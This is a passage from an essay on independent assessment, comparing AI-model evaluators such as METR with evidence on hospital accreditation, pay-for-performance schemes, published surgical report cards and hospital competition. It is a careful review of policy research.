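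A pool would weaken that incentive if someone other than the developer decided who got the money. It needn't be expensive. If six companies each needed a $1 million audit every year, and a second team repeated a fifth of the work at proportionate cost, the pool would need $7.2 million, or $1.2 million per company. Whoever ran the pool would have to know enough to set a fair price. In Gujarat, the pool paid auditors almost twice what factories had been paying, and at the old market rate auditors would have made up measurements.

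A funding pool wouldn't stop assessors from depending on developers for access, though. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (free use of their models). A pool could pay for the tokens, but a developer could still refuse to show an assessor an unreleased model, so the assessor might soften a report to keep its access.

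#### Fixed terms

A fixed term can mean a maximum, after which the developer must change assessors, or a guarantee that the developer can't dismiss the assessor early. Gujarat's three-year maximum didn't keep factory auditors honest, probably because a reputation for leniency would help them win their next client. In finance, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission backed a similar limit, compulsory rotation of company auditors, before Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, but Congress left it out.

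A maximum term for AI assessors would also mean losing expertise. METR had spent about a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before it got employee-level access. A replacement would need time to learn how the company's systems work, and if it started in Anthropic's first tier, it would have less access and less freedom to publish than METR has now.

A guaranteed term looks more useful, because it would protect an assessor that had just published unfavorable findings. But it would also leave a developer stuck with an assessor that proved careless with secrets or incompetent. A public body could hear complaints from either side and decide whether to end the work, as long as the developer had to keep providing access in the meantime.

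#### A right to publish

METR's agreement shows that a developer can let an assessor publish its findings without keeping a veto. When developers refuse, the usual reason is secrecy. To protect secrets, six METR staff work behind an information barrier, so even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see what they see. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for sensitive information, the strictest of which limits it to a small internal group. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks, but they also mean that the six staff can't freely ask the rest of METR to check a difficult finding.

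Developers have also discussed barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would make it harder to carry secrets to a competitor. If the rule covered whole organisations and not just individuals, each assessor would depend on a single developer and lose the comparisons that help experienced assessors notice when something is unusual. Using separate teams within one organisation would largely avoid these problems, but it requires more specialists.

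Under Anthropic's tiers, a new assessor must earn the company's trust before it gains the right to publish. A better rule would let every assessor publish its conclusions and vary only how much confidential material each could see. SecureBio might then learn less than METR about how Anthropic's models work, but it wouldn't need Anthropic's permission to report that a safeguard had failed.

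## Whether accreditation makes organisations safer

Even an honest and thorough assessment can fail to make an organisation safer, because managers may ignore the findings or the standards may require things that hardly affect safety. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, and it often doesn't distinguish whether accredited hospitals are safer than others from whether accreditation made them safer.

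Accreditation can help a patient choose the safer of two hospitals even if the scheme mainly attracts hospitals that were safe already. A government considering whether to require accreditation needs to know whether the process improves hospitals, because a requirement would achieve little otherwise. Compulsory accreditation would also stop helping patients choose, since every hospital would hold the same certificate.

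### How a useless scheme can look effective

Suppose that accreditation does nothing at all. Of 100 hospitals, 50 are well funded and lose 10% of their seriously ill patients, and 50 are poorly funded and lose 12%. Accreditation costs money, so 40 of the well-funded hospitals sign up but only 10 of the others do. The average death rates are

$$\frac{40 \times 10\% + 10 \times 12\%}{50} = 10.4\% \quad \text{with accreditation, and}$$

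$$\frac{10 \times 10\% + 40 \times 12\%}{50} = 11.6\% \quad \text{without it.}$$

The gap of 1.2 points comes entirely from which hospitals signed up, an effect researchers call selection. Researchers can adjust for funding if they have the data, but they rarely have data on things like good management. Selection can also bias the comparison against members, as it did when chemical companies with worse records were more likely to join Responsible Care.

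Comparing a hospital with its own past avoids that problem but creates another. Suppose a hospital averages 20 serious infections a year, and the number varies by chance. After a bad year with 28, the board applies for accreditation. The next year's number will probably be close to 20, a fall of 29%, even if nobody has changed anything. This is regression to the mean, and in a before-and-after study the fall would look like an effect of accreditation.

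Assigning hospitals to accreditation at random deals with both problems, but researchers have almost never done it.

### Deaths and readmissions in American hospitals

The largest comparison is *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018), which covers 4,400 hospitals and about 4.2 million admissions of Medicare patients in 2014. Private accreditors had accredited 3,337 hospitals, and state agencies inspected the other 1,063. Lam and colleagues adjusted for patients' age, sex and other illnesses and for each hospital's size, location and teaching status, and compared hospitals within the same region.

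| Outcome | Accredited | State-inspected | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% | 0.4 points lower (0.1 to 0.8 lower) |
| Deaths within 30 days, 6 types of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% | None (0.3 lower to 0.3 higher) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% | 0.8 points lower (0.4 to 1.3 lower) |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% | 0.3 points higher (1.2 lower to 1.6 higher) |
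| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 | 0.2 stars lower (0.1 to 0.3 lower) |

Lam and colleagues made four main comparisons, so they set the threshold for statistical significance at a P value of 0.0125 instead of the usual 0.05. The gap in deaths among medical patients had a P value of 0.03, so they concluded that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality. The figures don't support so strong a conclusion. A gap of 0.4 percentage points would mean one fewer death for every 250 patients, which is a lot if accreditation caused it. But selection could also explain a gap of that size, since Lam and colleagues expected better-resourced hospitals to be the ones that chose accreditation.

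The study also can't show what happens to a hospital that nobody inspects, because state agencies inspected all the unaccredited hospitals. PSNet's *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (2018), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, suggested that private and state inspection may have become more similar in method and effectiveness.

The Joint Commission disputed the study, and its position appears in the American College of Surgeons' *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, a column that otherwise gives its author's personal views. The column points out that 93% of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds and none was a major teaching hospital. Large hospitals treat the sickest patients, and the billing records that Lam and colleagues used don't show how sick each patient was. Four of the six operations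 are also rare in small hospitals, so the surgical comparison was based almost entirely on hip replacements.

The column then applies the differences to the three million patients with the medical conditions in the study and calculates 12,000 fewer deaths and 24,000 fewer readmissions at accredited hospitals.

The point about surgery is persuasive, but the estimate of lives saved isn't, because it relies on a comparison that the same column calls invalid. Even if the comparison were sound, the confidence interval would run from about 3,000 to 24,000 deaths. Differences between the two groups could also bias the result in either direction, since sicker patients would make the accredited hospitals look worse and bigger budgets would make them look better.

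A hospital's choice of accreditor seems to make little difference to patient outcomes. Lam and colleagues found no significant differences in deaths or readmissions between hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission and those that used its competitors. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large Joint Commission hospitals with 97 that used DNV, which visits every year instead of every three and requires ISO 9001 certification. The only significant difference among 24 measures was in deaths from heart failure, which were lower at the Joint Commission hospitals (11.1% against 11.7%). However, 24 tests at the usual threshold would produce about one such result by chance.

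This evidence is weak because Kayfes didn't adjust for other differences between the hospitals, and the article gives two different figures for sepsis care at the Joint Commission's hospitals. Still, it gives no sign that yearly visits produce better results than visits every three years.

### Better scores on recommended treatment

Accreditation has more support from studies of how hospital staff deliver care than from studies of what happens to patients. Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues (2011), in *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures*, tracked 16 measures of recommended care for heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, such as the share of heart attack patients who got aspirin on arrival. After adjustment for starting scores and hospital characteristics, the overall score rose between 2004 and 2008 by 16.1 points at 2,917 hospitals that had Joint Commission accreditation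 throughout and by 12.0 points at 762 that never had it. By 2008, 84% of the accredited hospitals scored above 90%, compared with 69% of the others, again after adjustment.

Regression to the mean can't explain this result, because the accredited hospitals started ahead and widened their lead. Selection still could, because the accredited hospitals were larger and more often urban, and may have had more money for staff to work on these measures. They had also been required to send such data to the Joint Commission since 2002, although their scores didn't count towards accreditation.

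Four of the five researchers worked for the Joint Commission, one as its president, so they had an interest in a favourable answer. But the researchers openly acknowledged the main weakness and called for research on whether accreditation improves hospitals or only identifies those that would have improved anyway.

Shaw and colleagues compared health-care accreditation with ISO 9001 certification at 73 European hospitals, where assessors scored four clinical services on a scale from 0 to 4. Accreditation and certification were both associated with stronger clinical leadership, better safety systems and more regular review of clinical work. Neither was associated with organising treatment as medical evidence recommends.

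These results are fragile. Shaw and colleagues made 48 comparisons with hospitals that had neither accreditation nor certification. Eight were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Six of the eight involved hospitals that had both accreditation and certification, and only ten hospitals had both. They acknowledged that hospitals that volunteer for two schemes may simply be high achievers.

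*Impact of quality strategies on hospital outputs* (Suñol, Vallejo and colleagues, 2009) describes an earlier European project that surveyed 389 hospitals and audited 89. The project concluded that both internal quality programmes and external assessment had beneficial effects. According to Shaw and colleagues, the project's accredited hospitals also scored higher than those with ISO certification.

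But the project's safety score counted things such as hand-rub dispensers, locked drug cupboards and clear fire exits. Accreditors check such things too, so a hospital that had just prepared for a survey would naturally do well. The auditors also visited only hospitals from the top and bottom quarters for quality improvement, which makes any link between quality programmes and results look stronger than it would across all hospitals.

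### Why better treatment may not show up as fewer deaths

Schmaltz and colleagues and Lam and colleagues could both be right. In 2008, 96.0% of eligible heart attack patients at accredited hospitals got aspirin on arrival, compared with 88.6% at other hospitals. Suppose that a treatment with the same gap cuts the risk of death from 12% to 10%. The difference in death rates between the two groups of hospitals would then be

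$$(0.960 - 0.886) \times 2\text{ points} \approx 0.15\text{ points}.$$

Saving about one life for every 680 patients, or 0.15 percentage points, is a real benefit. But Lam and colleagues' estimate for medical conditions had a margin of error of roughly 0.35 percentage points either way, so even a study of more than four million admissions would probably fail to detect an effect that small.

Some process measures are also only loosely connected to survival. At accredited hospitals, the share of smokers treated for heart attacks who received advice to quit rose from 74.5% to 97.2%. Staff can reach that figure by giving every smoker a leaflet and recording it in the notes, whether or not anyone quits.

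A target can encourage bad treatment. One measure of pneumonia care originally rewarded hospitals for giving antibiotics within four hours of arrival. Doctors complained that this pushed them to give antibiotics before they knew whether a patient had pneumonia, and the limit later became six hours.

Death rates depend heavily on how sick patients are when they arrive. Process measures largely avoid this problem by counting only patients who should get the treatment, and are therefore better at showing whether a hospital responds to outside pressure. Death rates are a better measure of whether the response helped patients, provided that the study is large and the groups are comparable.

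### The South African trial

*External inspection of compliance with standards for improved healthcare outcomes* (Flodgren, Gonçalves-Bradley and Pomey, 2016) is a review for the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence. It found only two rigorous studies of inspection. One examined an English programme of infection inspections and found no statistically significant effect on MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics.

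The other was a randomised trial in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal, reported in *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003). The province had just hired a southern African accreditor, COHSASA, to work with its public hospitals. Ten of the trial's 20 hospitals, chosen at random, entered the accreditation programme while the other ten waited. COHSASA measured how far each hospital complied with its standards, and a separate research team measured eight indicators of quality, including sanitation, the completeness of medical records and patient satisfaction.

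After about two years, average compliance at the hospitals in the programme had risen from 48% to 78%. It stayed at 43% in the other group. But the median effect on the eight quality indicators was only 2.4 points, with individual results ranging from a loss of 1.9 to a gain of 11.8. The only significant improvement was in nurses' own opinion of clinical quality and teamwork. If accreditation had no effect and the indicators were independent, the chance of at least one such result among eight would still be

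$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%.$$

The trial is the best evidence that accreditation changes hospitals, because selection can't explain a gain of 30 points. Its results are much less encouraging on whether those changes help patients, and it didn't measure deaths. Nurses knew which group they were in, and COHSASA scored hospitals it had coached, which may have inflated both favourable results. But twenty hospitals may be too few to detect a modest benefit, and two years may be too short for new procedures to affect patients.

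### What 76 studies add up to

Less selective reviews are more favourable. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (Hussein, Pavlova and colleagues, 2021) identified 76 studies from 22 countries and set aside seven of poor quality. Of the remaining studies, 26 covered performance measures such as following treatment guidelines; 18 of these favoured accreditation and 8 found no clear effect. Patients also tended to have shorter stays in accredited hospitals. Accreditation had no consistent link with patient satisfaction or readmissions, and the results on deaths and infections conflicted.

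A count like this gives a before-and-after study of one hospital the same weight as a study of thousands. Twenty-one of the 76 studies covered a single hospital, and 30 used a before-and-after design, in which regression to the mean can look like an effect of accreditation. The South African trial was the only randomised one. Hussein and colleagues, one of whom worked for Saudi Arabia's hospital accreditor, accepted that the evidence on causation was inconclusive but still concluded that accreditation stimulates improvement.

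The Joint Commission's own count has the same problem. According to the American College of Surgeons' column, 135 of 170 articles on accreditation and certification had positive findings. Such totals will be too high if hospitals and journals are less interested in reporting that an expensive programme made no difference.

The more favourable studies of mortality came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Lam and colleagues cite research on 31 Danish hospitals, which found lower mortality in fully accredited hospitals than in partially accredited ones. All the hospitals had gone through the same national programme, so the result doesn't depend on which hospitals volunteered. But a well-run hospital is likely both to do better in an accreditation survey and to keep more patients alive, so the result can't show that complying with the standards saved lives.

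### Injuries at certified workplaces

Factories and warehouses provide a clearer test, because workplace injuries are common and employers must record them. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was an international standard for managing health and safety at work. It required companies to identify hazards, set safety targets, train staff and investigate accidents. Outside auditors then certified the management system.

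Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?*, matched certification companies' client records with US government injury data for 1995 to 2016. Workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification. After certification, their injuries and illnesses also fell by about 20% relative to similar workplaces without it.

This is better evidence than most hospital studies provide, because the comparison group shows what happened at similar workplaces over the same years. It doesn't prove that certification reduced injuries, since managers may seek certification just as they start a wider safety campaign that would have reduced injuries anyway. Employers also report the injuries themselves, and a certified company might record fewer of them to protect its certificate.

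*Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) avoided the problem of timing by studying workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency chose at random for inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4% at those workplaces compared with similar, eligible workplaces that the agency did not choose, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. This is strong evidence that outside inspection can make an organisation safer. But the inspectors worked for the state and could impose fines, so a private assessor without such powers might achieve less.

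Employers also pay for many of these injuries through insurance premiums and lost work, so they have their own reasons to act on what an inspector finds. The same is true of accidents at chemical plants.

### How an inspection changes an organisation

Hussein and colleagues found benefits before, during and after surveys, but how long they last seems to vary. Mortality at US hospitals returned to its earlier level after unannounced surveys, which suggests that staff took extra care only briefly. At a hospital in the United Arab Emirates, compliance with quality measures rose before the survey, dropped immediately afterwards and then held steady. Unlike extra vigilance, new routines and equipment can remain in place after a survey ends.

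Preparing for accreditation can also strain staff. Hussein and colleagues cite four studies of job stress, all of which linked accreditation with more stress. In one, nurses reported more anxiety and depression during preparation, although their sleep and job satisfaction improved after the survey. Hussein and colleagues recommended support from managers and better-designed standards to reduce the strain.

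Organisations with the most room to improve seem to gain the most from accreditation. One study in the 2021 review, of hospitals that introduced accreditation at different times, found significant improvement in processes that had been below target in the six months before the survey. Regression to the mean would produce some of that improvement, but the staggered timing helps to separate it from the effect of accreditation, because hospitals not yet accredited serve as a comparison.

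The effect may also wear off over repeated rounds. Pomey, Lemieux-Charles and colleagues (2010), in *Does accreditation stimulate change?*, studied five Canadian health-care organisations. The organisations worked hardest for their first accreditation visit and benefited most over the next few cycles, but after about ten years they began to find accreditation less challenging. An accreditor that wants to keep improving its members therefore has to keep raising its standards.

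How inspectors handle a finding probably matters too. Hovlid, Høifødt and colleagues (2015) argued in *A retrospective review of how nonconformities are expressed and finalized* that researchers don't understand well how inspections affect organisations, and that the effect may depend on how inspectors explain a failure and follow it up. Suppose an inspector finds an unlabelled syringe. If the inspector reports that a nurse forgot the label, the hospital will probably remind the nurse. If the inspector reports that the ward has no reliable way of labelling drugs in an emergency, managers have to change how the ward works, and the inspector can come back to check that they did. If the inspector accepts a written plan as proof of the change, managers have less reason to complete it.

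Accreditation won't make organisations safer if its standards have little to do with safety. *The evidence base for US joint commission hospital accreditation standards* (Ibrahim, Reynolds and colleagues, 2022) examined 20 new Joint Commission requirements and the research that the commission cited for them. The citations fully supported six requirements, partly supported another six and did not support the remaining eight. Some of those eight may still be sensible, because some precautions, such as keeping fire exits clear, don't need a clinical trial to justify them. But a hospital can spend money and staff time on meeting a requirement without anyone knowing whether it protects patients, and surveyors will still record an improvement.

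## Whether payment terms, published ratings and competition make organisations safer

A hospital that passes an accreditation survey usually earns nothing extra for being safer than the standards require. Supporters of payment terms, published ratings and competition want to use them to reward that extra safety. But such rewards depend on measuring safety, and hospitals can sometimes raise their scores without improving care.

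### Bonuses for American hospitals

Medicare began testing bonuses in 2003 through the Premier Hospital Quality Incentive Demonstration, which scored hospitals that volunteered on their care for a few conditions, such as heart attacks and pneumonia. At first, the best tenth of hospitals for each condition received a 2% bonus on their Medicare payments for that condition, and the next tenth received 1%. A hospital that earned $5 million a year from Medicare for treating heart attacks could gain at most $100,000 a year for that care.

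Jha, Joynt and colleagues (2012), in *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes*, compared 252 hospitals in the Premier pay-for-performance scheme with 3,363 others, using records of more than six million patients. At the start, about 12.4% of patients in both groups died within 30 days. After six years the rate was 11.8% at the Premier hospitals and 11.7% at the others. The bonuses made no difference even for heart attacks and heart bypass surgery, where deaths counted towards the score, or at hospitals that started with poor results.

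The comparison hospitals were already publishing their scores, so the study measures the effect of adding bonuses to publication, not the effect of bonuses alone. In *Premier Pay for Performance and Patient Outcomes*, a set of letters about the study, Rodriguez, Rafelson and colleagues (2012) also asked what private insurers had been doing at both groups of hospitals. If the comparison hospitals were earning similar bonuses from private insurers, the study would understate the effect of bonuses.

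Arnold Epstein, the study's senior author, blamed the scheme's design. He said in Harvard School of Public Health's *With Pay-for-Performance Expanding Across U.S. Under Affordable Care Act* (2012) that the bonuses were too small and mostly rewarded things other than patients' results. A later study of early and late adopters of such schemes, reported by Healthcare Dive, concluded that extra years were unlikely to make them work for patients.

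### Advancing Quality in England

In October 2008, all 24 eligible hospital trusts in north-west England joined Advancing Quality, a more generous scheme modelled on Premier. In the first year, hospitals in the top quarter earned a 4% bonus on the treatments covered and those in the next quarter earned 2%. Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives*, put the total at stake at £3.2 million a year, or about £133,000 per trust. The hospitals also got training, software and specialist nurses, and their executives agreed to spend each bonus on the clinical team that had earned it.

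An early study, *Reduced mortality with hospital pay for performance in England* (Sutton, Nikolova and colleagues, 2012), covered 134,435 patients with pneumonia, heart failure or heart attacks, admitted in the 18 months before and after the scheme began. The scheme cut the death rate by an estimated 1.3 percentage points, equivalent to 890 fewer deaths (95% confidence interval 260 to 1,500). Most of the reduction was among pneumonia patients.

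The figure of 1.3 points combines two comparisons. Measured against the same three conditions elsewhere in England, deaths in the north-west fell by 0.88 points. Sutton and colleagues also subtracted the change in six conditions that earned no bonus, and deaths from those had risen by 0.39 points in the north-west relative to the rest of England. The combined estimate is therefore

$$0.88 - (-0.39) = 1.27 \approx 1.3\text{ points}.$$

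Almost a third of the apparent benefit came from a rise in deaths among other patients. That rise may have been chance, but if the scheme caused it, it was a harm and not part of the benefit. The first comparison alone would put the number of deaths avoided at about 600.

Even that number depends on which hospitals are used for comparison. Kreif, Grieve and colleagues (2015), in *Examination of the Synthetic Control Method for Evaluating Health Policies*, repeated the analysis using hospitals from elsewhere in England, weighted so that their earlier death rates matched those in the north-west. The fall in deaths shrank to 0.45 points and was no longer statistically significant. The rise in deaths from the other six conditions grew to 0.90 points and became significant.

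Kristensen, Meacock and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term effect of hospital pay for performance on mortality in England*, followed the scheme for 42 months. Deaths from the covered conditions kept falling in the north-west, but they fell faster elsewhere. By the end, the north-west's advantage was only 0.1 percentage points (95% confidence interval from 0.6 points lower mortality to 0.3 points higher).

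It isn't clear why the advantage disappeared. In April 2010, just as the second part of the follow-up began, the scheme stopped paying bonuses and started withholding money from hospitals that missed their targets. Two regions in southern England introduced similar penalties in the same month, which made some of the comparison hospitals less suitable for comparison. If Kreif and colleagues are right, the advantage may have been small to begin with.

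#### Patients who earned no bonus

A hospital that moves staff and equipment towards patients who earn it a bonus may neglect other patients. Britteon and colleagues looked for this among 3.7 million emergency patients with 50 conditions outside the scheme. The death rate rose by 0.32 percentage points among patients whose doctors treated none of the covered conditions and had no close colleagues who did. Those doctors had no reason to change how they worked, so the most likely explanation is that their hospitals had diverted shared resources.

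The effect was smaller when a patient's doctor also treated covered conditions, falling by 0.008 points for each such patient the doctor saw per quarter. Doctors may have applied what the scheme taught them to everyone in their care. On these estimates, the harm would be cancelled out for a doctor who saw

$$0.321 \div 0.008 \approx 40$$

covered patients a quarter. The average was 33. Across all 3.7 million patients, deaths rose by 0.22 points, which wasn't statistically significant but would be enough to offset the early gains among covered patients.

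These results fit the theory of incomplete contracts, because the buyer paid for the care it specified and may have received less care of other kinds.

#### Trends that started earlier

Payment schemes can also get credit for improvements that were already under way. In April 2004, Britain began paying family doctors for meeting quality targets. Serumaga and colleagues tracked 400,000 patients with high blood pressure month by month for seven years. According to their data, reproduced in *History Bias, Study Design, and the Unfulfilled Promise of Pay-for-Performance Policies*, the share of patients starting drug treatment in a typical month rose from about 7.9% in the first half of 2001 to about 9.1% two years later, before the payments began. The payments had no detectable effect on that trend, but a simple comparison of averages before and after 2004 would have shown an improvement.

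In *Pay for performance for hospitals*, a Cochrane review, Mathes, Pieper and colleagues (2019) reviewed 27 studies of such schemes. They rated the evidence as very uncertain and concluded that any effect on patients was small at most, whatever the scheme's design.

### Contracts in Afghanistan and Cambodia

Hospitals in England and the United States already provided a reasonable standard of care, so a bonus could add only a little. But Afghanistan had very few clinics in 2002. Its new government and foreign donors hired non-governmental organisations to run basic health services in 31 of 34 provinces. The share of the population within walking distance of a clinic rose from 9% in 2002 to 67% in 2015, according to *Factors influencing performance by contracted non-state providers* (Salehi, Saljuqi and colleagues, 2018).

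Each contract listed the services to provide and set targets for them. A team from Johns Hopkins University and an Indian research institute, independent of the contractors, scored performance between 2004 and 2013 and surveyed households. Contracts ran for an average of 26 months, and a contractor had to pass a performance review to get an extension.

The donors paid in different ways. The US aid agency reimbursed contractors for the services they reported, such as the number of births in clinics. The World Bank paid a lump sum, let the contractor decide how to spend it and judged it mainly on outcomes. Contractors preferred the lump sum because it gave them more freedom. Government officials preferred reimbursement because it allowed closer supervision. However, reimbursement also gave contractors a reason to exaggerate their figures. Some of the people Salehi and colleagues interviewed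 doubted the contractors' own data, and said it had become more reliable once a third party began checking it.

No province was a comparison group, and foreign aid was paying for much other rebuilding at the time. Salehi and colleagues relied on interviews and focus groups with officials, donors and health workers, not patients. Walking distance to a clinic measures access and is weak evidence of whether treatment there was safe.

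In 1999 Cambodia's government randomly chose districts where it could hire outside organisations to manage health services, with contractual targets for the care of mothers and children. Bloom, Bhushan and colleagues (2006), in *Contracting for Health*, found that the targeted services improved by about half a standard deviation compared with districts not chosen, while other services changed little. The contracts also brought more public money, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the contract terms from that of the extra funding.

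Payment terms seem to work best for results that are easy to count and that a provider can achieve with money and management, such as opening clinics and keeping them staffed, which is easier than reducing deaths at an established hospital.

### Heart surgery report cards

Published ratings can put pressure on hospitals without any change in what buyers pay. In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around a blocked artery. Pennsylvania followed in November 1992, and that year both states began naming individual surgeons. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill the patients were, a step called risk adjustment.

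Deaths after bypass surgery in New York fell sharply, and several studies credited the report cards. But those studies counted only patients who had the operation. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (*Is More Information Better?*, 2003) suspected that surgeons were turning away the sickest patients.

To test this, the researchers used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for all elderly Americans who had a heart attack or a bypass operation. A hospital can decide whom to operate on, but it has little control over who arrives with a heart attack. If only the surgery patients became healthier, hospitals were probably choosing healthier patients for surgery. The researchers measured roughly how ill patients had been by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

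| Average hospital cost in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | –7.0% |
| Bypass patients, all other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, all other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

The health of heart attack patients changed by similar amounts everywhere, but surgeons in the two states with report cards shifted towards operating on healthier patients. In those states, a heart attack patient's chance of a bypass within a year rose by between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points, from a base of about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for all of the increase. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

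One clear benefit of the report cards was that very ill patients became more likely to go to teaching hospitals, which probably suited them better. But overall, Dranove and colleagues found higher spending and worse health, particularly among sicker patients. Readmissions for heart failure rose by about half a percentage point. The average death rate rose by 0.45 percentage points, from a base of 33%, although that estimate was only marginally significant. The data end in 1994, so hospitals may have made improvements that took longer to appear.

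#### How risk adjustment can fail

Risk adjustment is supposed to remove the reward for avoiding sick patients. But it can adjust only for differences that appear in the data, and a surgeon who examines a patient can see much more.

Take a hypothetical surgeon with 200 patients who all have diabetes. In 150 of them it is mild, and 2% die after surgery. In the other 50 it is severe, and 10% die. The state's database records only that a patient has diabetes, so it predicts a 4% death rate for everyone. If the surgeon turns away 40 of the severe cases, the published death rate becomes

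$$\frac{150 \times 2\% + 10 \times 10\%}{160} = 2.5\%.$$

The surgeon now appears much better than predicted. But if 20% of the patients who were turned away die without the operation, deaths among the original 200 rise from 8 to 12, even though the published death rate has fallen by more than a third.

Even perfect data wouldn't entirely remove the temptation to avoid some patients, because luck has a large effect on small numbers. A surgeon who does 100 operations a year with a true death rate of 3% has about an 8% chance of six or more deaths, which would make the rate look at least twice as high as it really is. Dranove and colleagues point out that one bad year can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while one good year helps much less. A cautious surgeon may therefore avoid patients whose results are hard to predict.

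#### When publication led hospitals to improve

The best evidence for publication comes from Wisconsin, where a group of employers published a report ranking 24 hospitals that made the best and worst easy to spot. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, compared those hospitals with others in the state, which they had randomly assigned to receive either a private report on their own performance or no report. Where hospitals had low published scores, they did more to improve those areas than similar hospitals that received a private report or none.

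That study relied on the hospitals' own accounts of their efforts. The follow-up, *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005), found that results also improved in the clinical area the report covered, and that publication affected the hospitals' reputations among consumers. Market shares barely changed, so the hospitals seem to have responded to embarrassment rather than a loss of patients. The employers chose the 24 hospitals by location rather than at random, so other local differences could explain part of the result.

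The Hospitalist counted nearly a dozen other studies of whether public reporting encourages hospitals to work on quality, and they found fairly consistently that it does. But a provider can work on only a limited number of measures at once. The Commonwealth Fund reports that when Wisconsin began publishing measures for groups of doctors, performance improved in areas such as cholesterol control and breast cancer screening, but the doctors told researchers they had to choose which measures to act on.

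It's less clear that patients benefit. In a Cochrane review, Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues (2018) found only 12 sufficiently rigorous studies of the effects of publishing performance data, and judged the evidence too weak to guide policy.

The surgeons in New York and the hospitals in Wisconsin were both protecting their reputations. The surgeons could do this by choosing different patients, which is easy when they can refuse or postpone an operation. A maternity ward has much less choice about whom it admits, so improving care is a more practical way to raise its score.

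### Hospital competition in England

England has tried hospital competition twice, with different rules on price. In the first trial, from 1991 to 1997, local health authorities and some family doctors bought care from hospitals and negotiated the price. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) compared hospitals with many nearby rivals to those with few, both while this market operated and after it ended. Where there was more competition, waiting times fell but more heart attack patients died. Buyers could see how long patients waited, but nobody published hospitals' death rates until 1999.

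From 2006, patients could choose among hospitals, and the government set a national price for each treatment. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that heart attack deaths then fell faster where hospitals had more rivals. A one-standard-deviation increase in competition was associated with an extra fall of about 0.3 percentage points a year. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) also found fewer deaths in more competitive areas, along with shorter stays and no increase in spending.

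#### Why the price rule could matter

When the price is fixed, a hospital can attract patients only by being better or more convenient. An improvement pays for itself if

$$(p - c) \times \Delta N > \Delta F,$$

where $p$ is the price, $c$ is the cost of treating one more patient, $\Delta N$ is the number of extra patients it attracts and $\Delta F$ is what the improvement costs.

Suppose a hospital receives £5,000 for an operation that costs it £4,000, and better night staffing would cost £300,000 a year. If rivals are nearby, better staffing might attract 400 of their patients and earn the hospital £400,000 after the cost of the operations, so the hospital goes ahead. If the only rival is far away, better staffing might attract 100 patients and earn £100,000, so the hospital doesn't go ahead.

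When buyers negotiate the price but can't see death rates, more competition puts more pressure on hospitals to cut whatever buyers can't see. If the hospital treats 10,000 patients a year, better night staffing adds £30 to the cost of treating each one. A rival without that staffing can offer a lower price and win the contract.

The price rule may not explain the whole difference between the two periods. By 2006, the government was spending much more on health care, setting strict targets for waiting times and publishing more information about hospitals.

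#### The critics' reply

Pollock, Macfarlane and colleagues (2011), in *No evidence that patient choice in the NHS saves lives*, objected that people having a heart attack don't choose a hospital, because an ambulance takes them to one. The reforms gave choice to patients waiting for planned treatment, so it isn't obvious how the reforms could have saved heart attack patients. Hospitals with many rivals are also mostly in cities, where survival may have been improving faster for other reasons. Cooper and colleagues compared changes over time, which removes permanent differences between cities and the countryside but wouldn't remove the effect of a new treatment that reached city hospitals first.

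Supporters answer that heart attack deaths indicate how well a whole hospital is run. Bloom, Propper and colleagues (2015) offered some support for this in *The Impact of Competition on Management Quality*. Governments avoid closing hospitals in areas where they expect a tight election, so those areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to quality. Bloom and colleagues used this pattern to estimate that one additional rival raised a hospital's management score by 0.4 standard deviations and improved survival after heart attacks.

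Newer evidence on patients who do choose is less favourable. *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2021) studied hip replacements, knee replacements and heart bypass surgery. After the 2006 reform, public hospitals with more rivals provided worse care for hip and knee patients, who also waited longer. The study found no effect for bypass patients.

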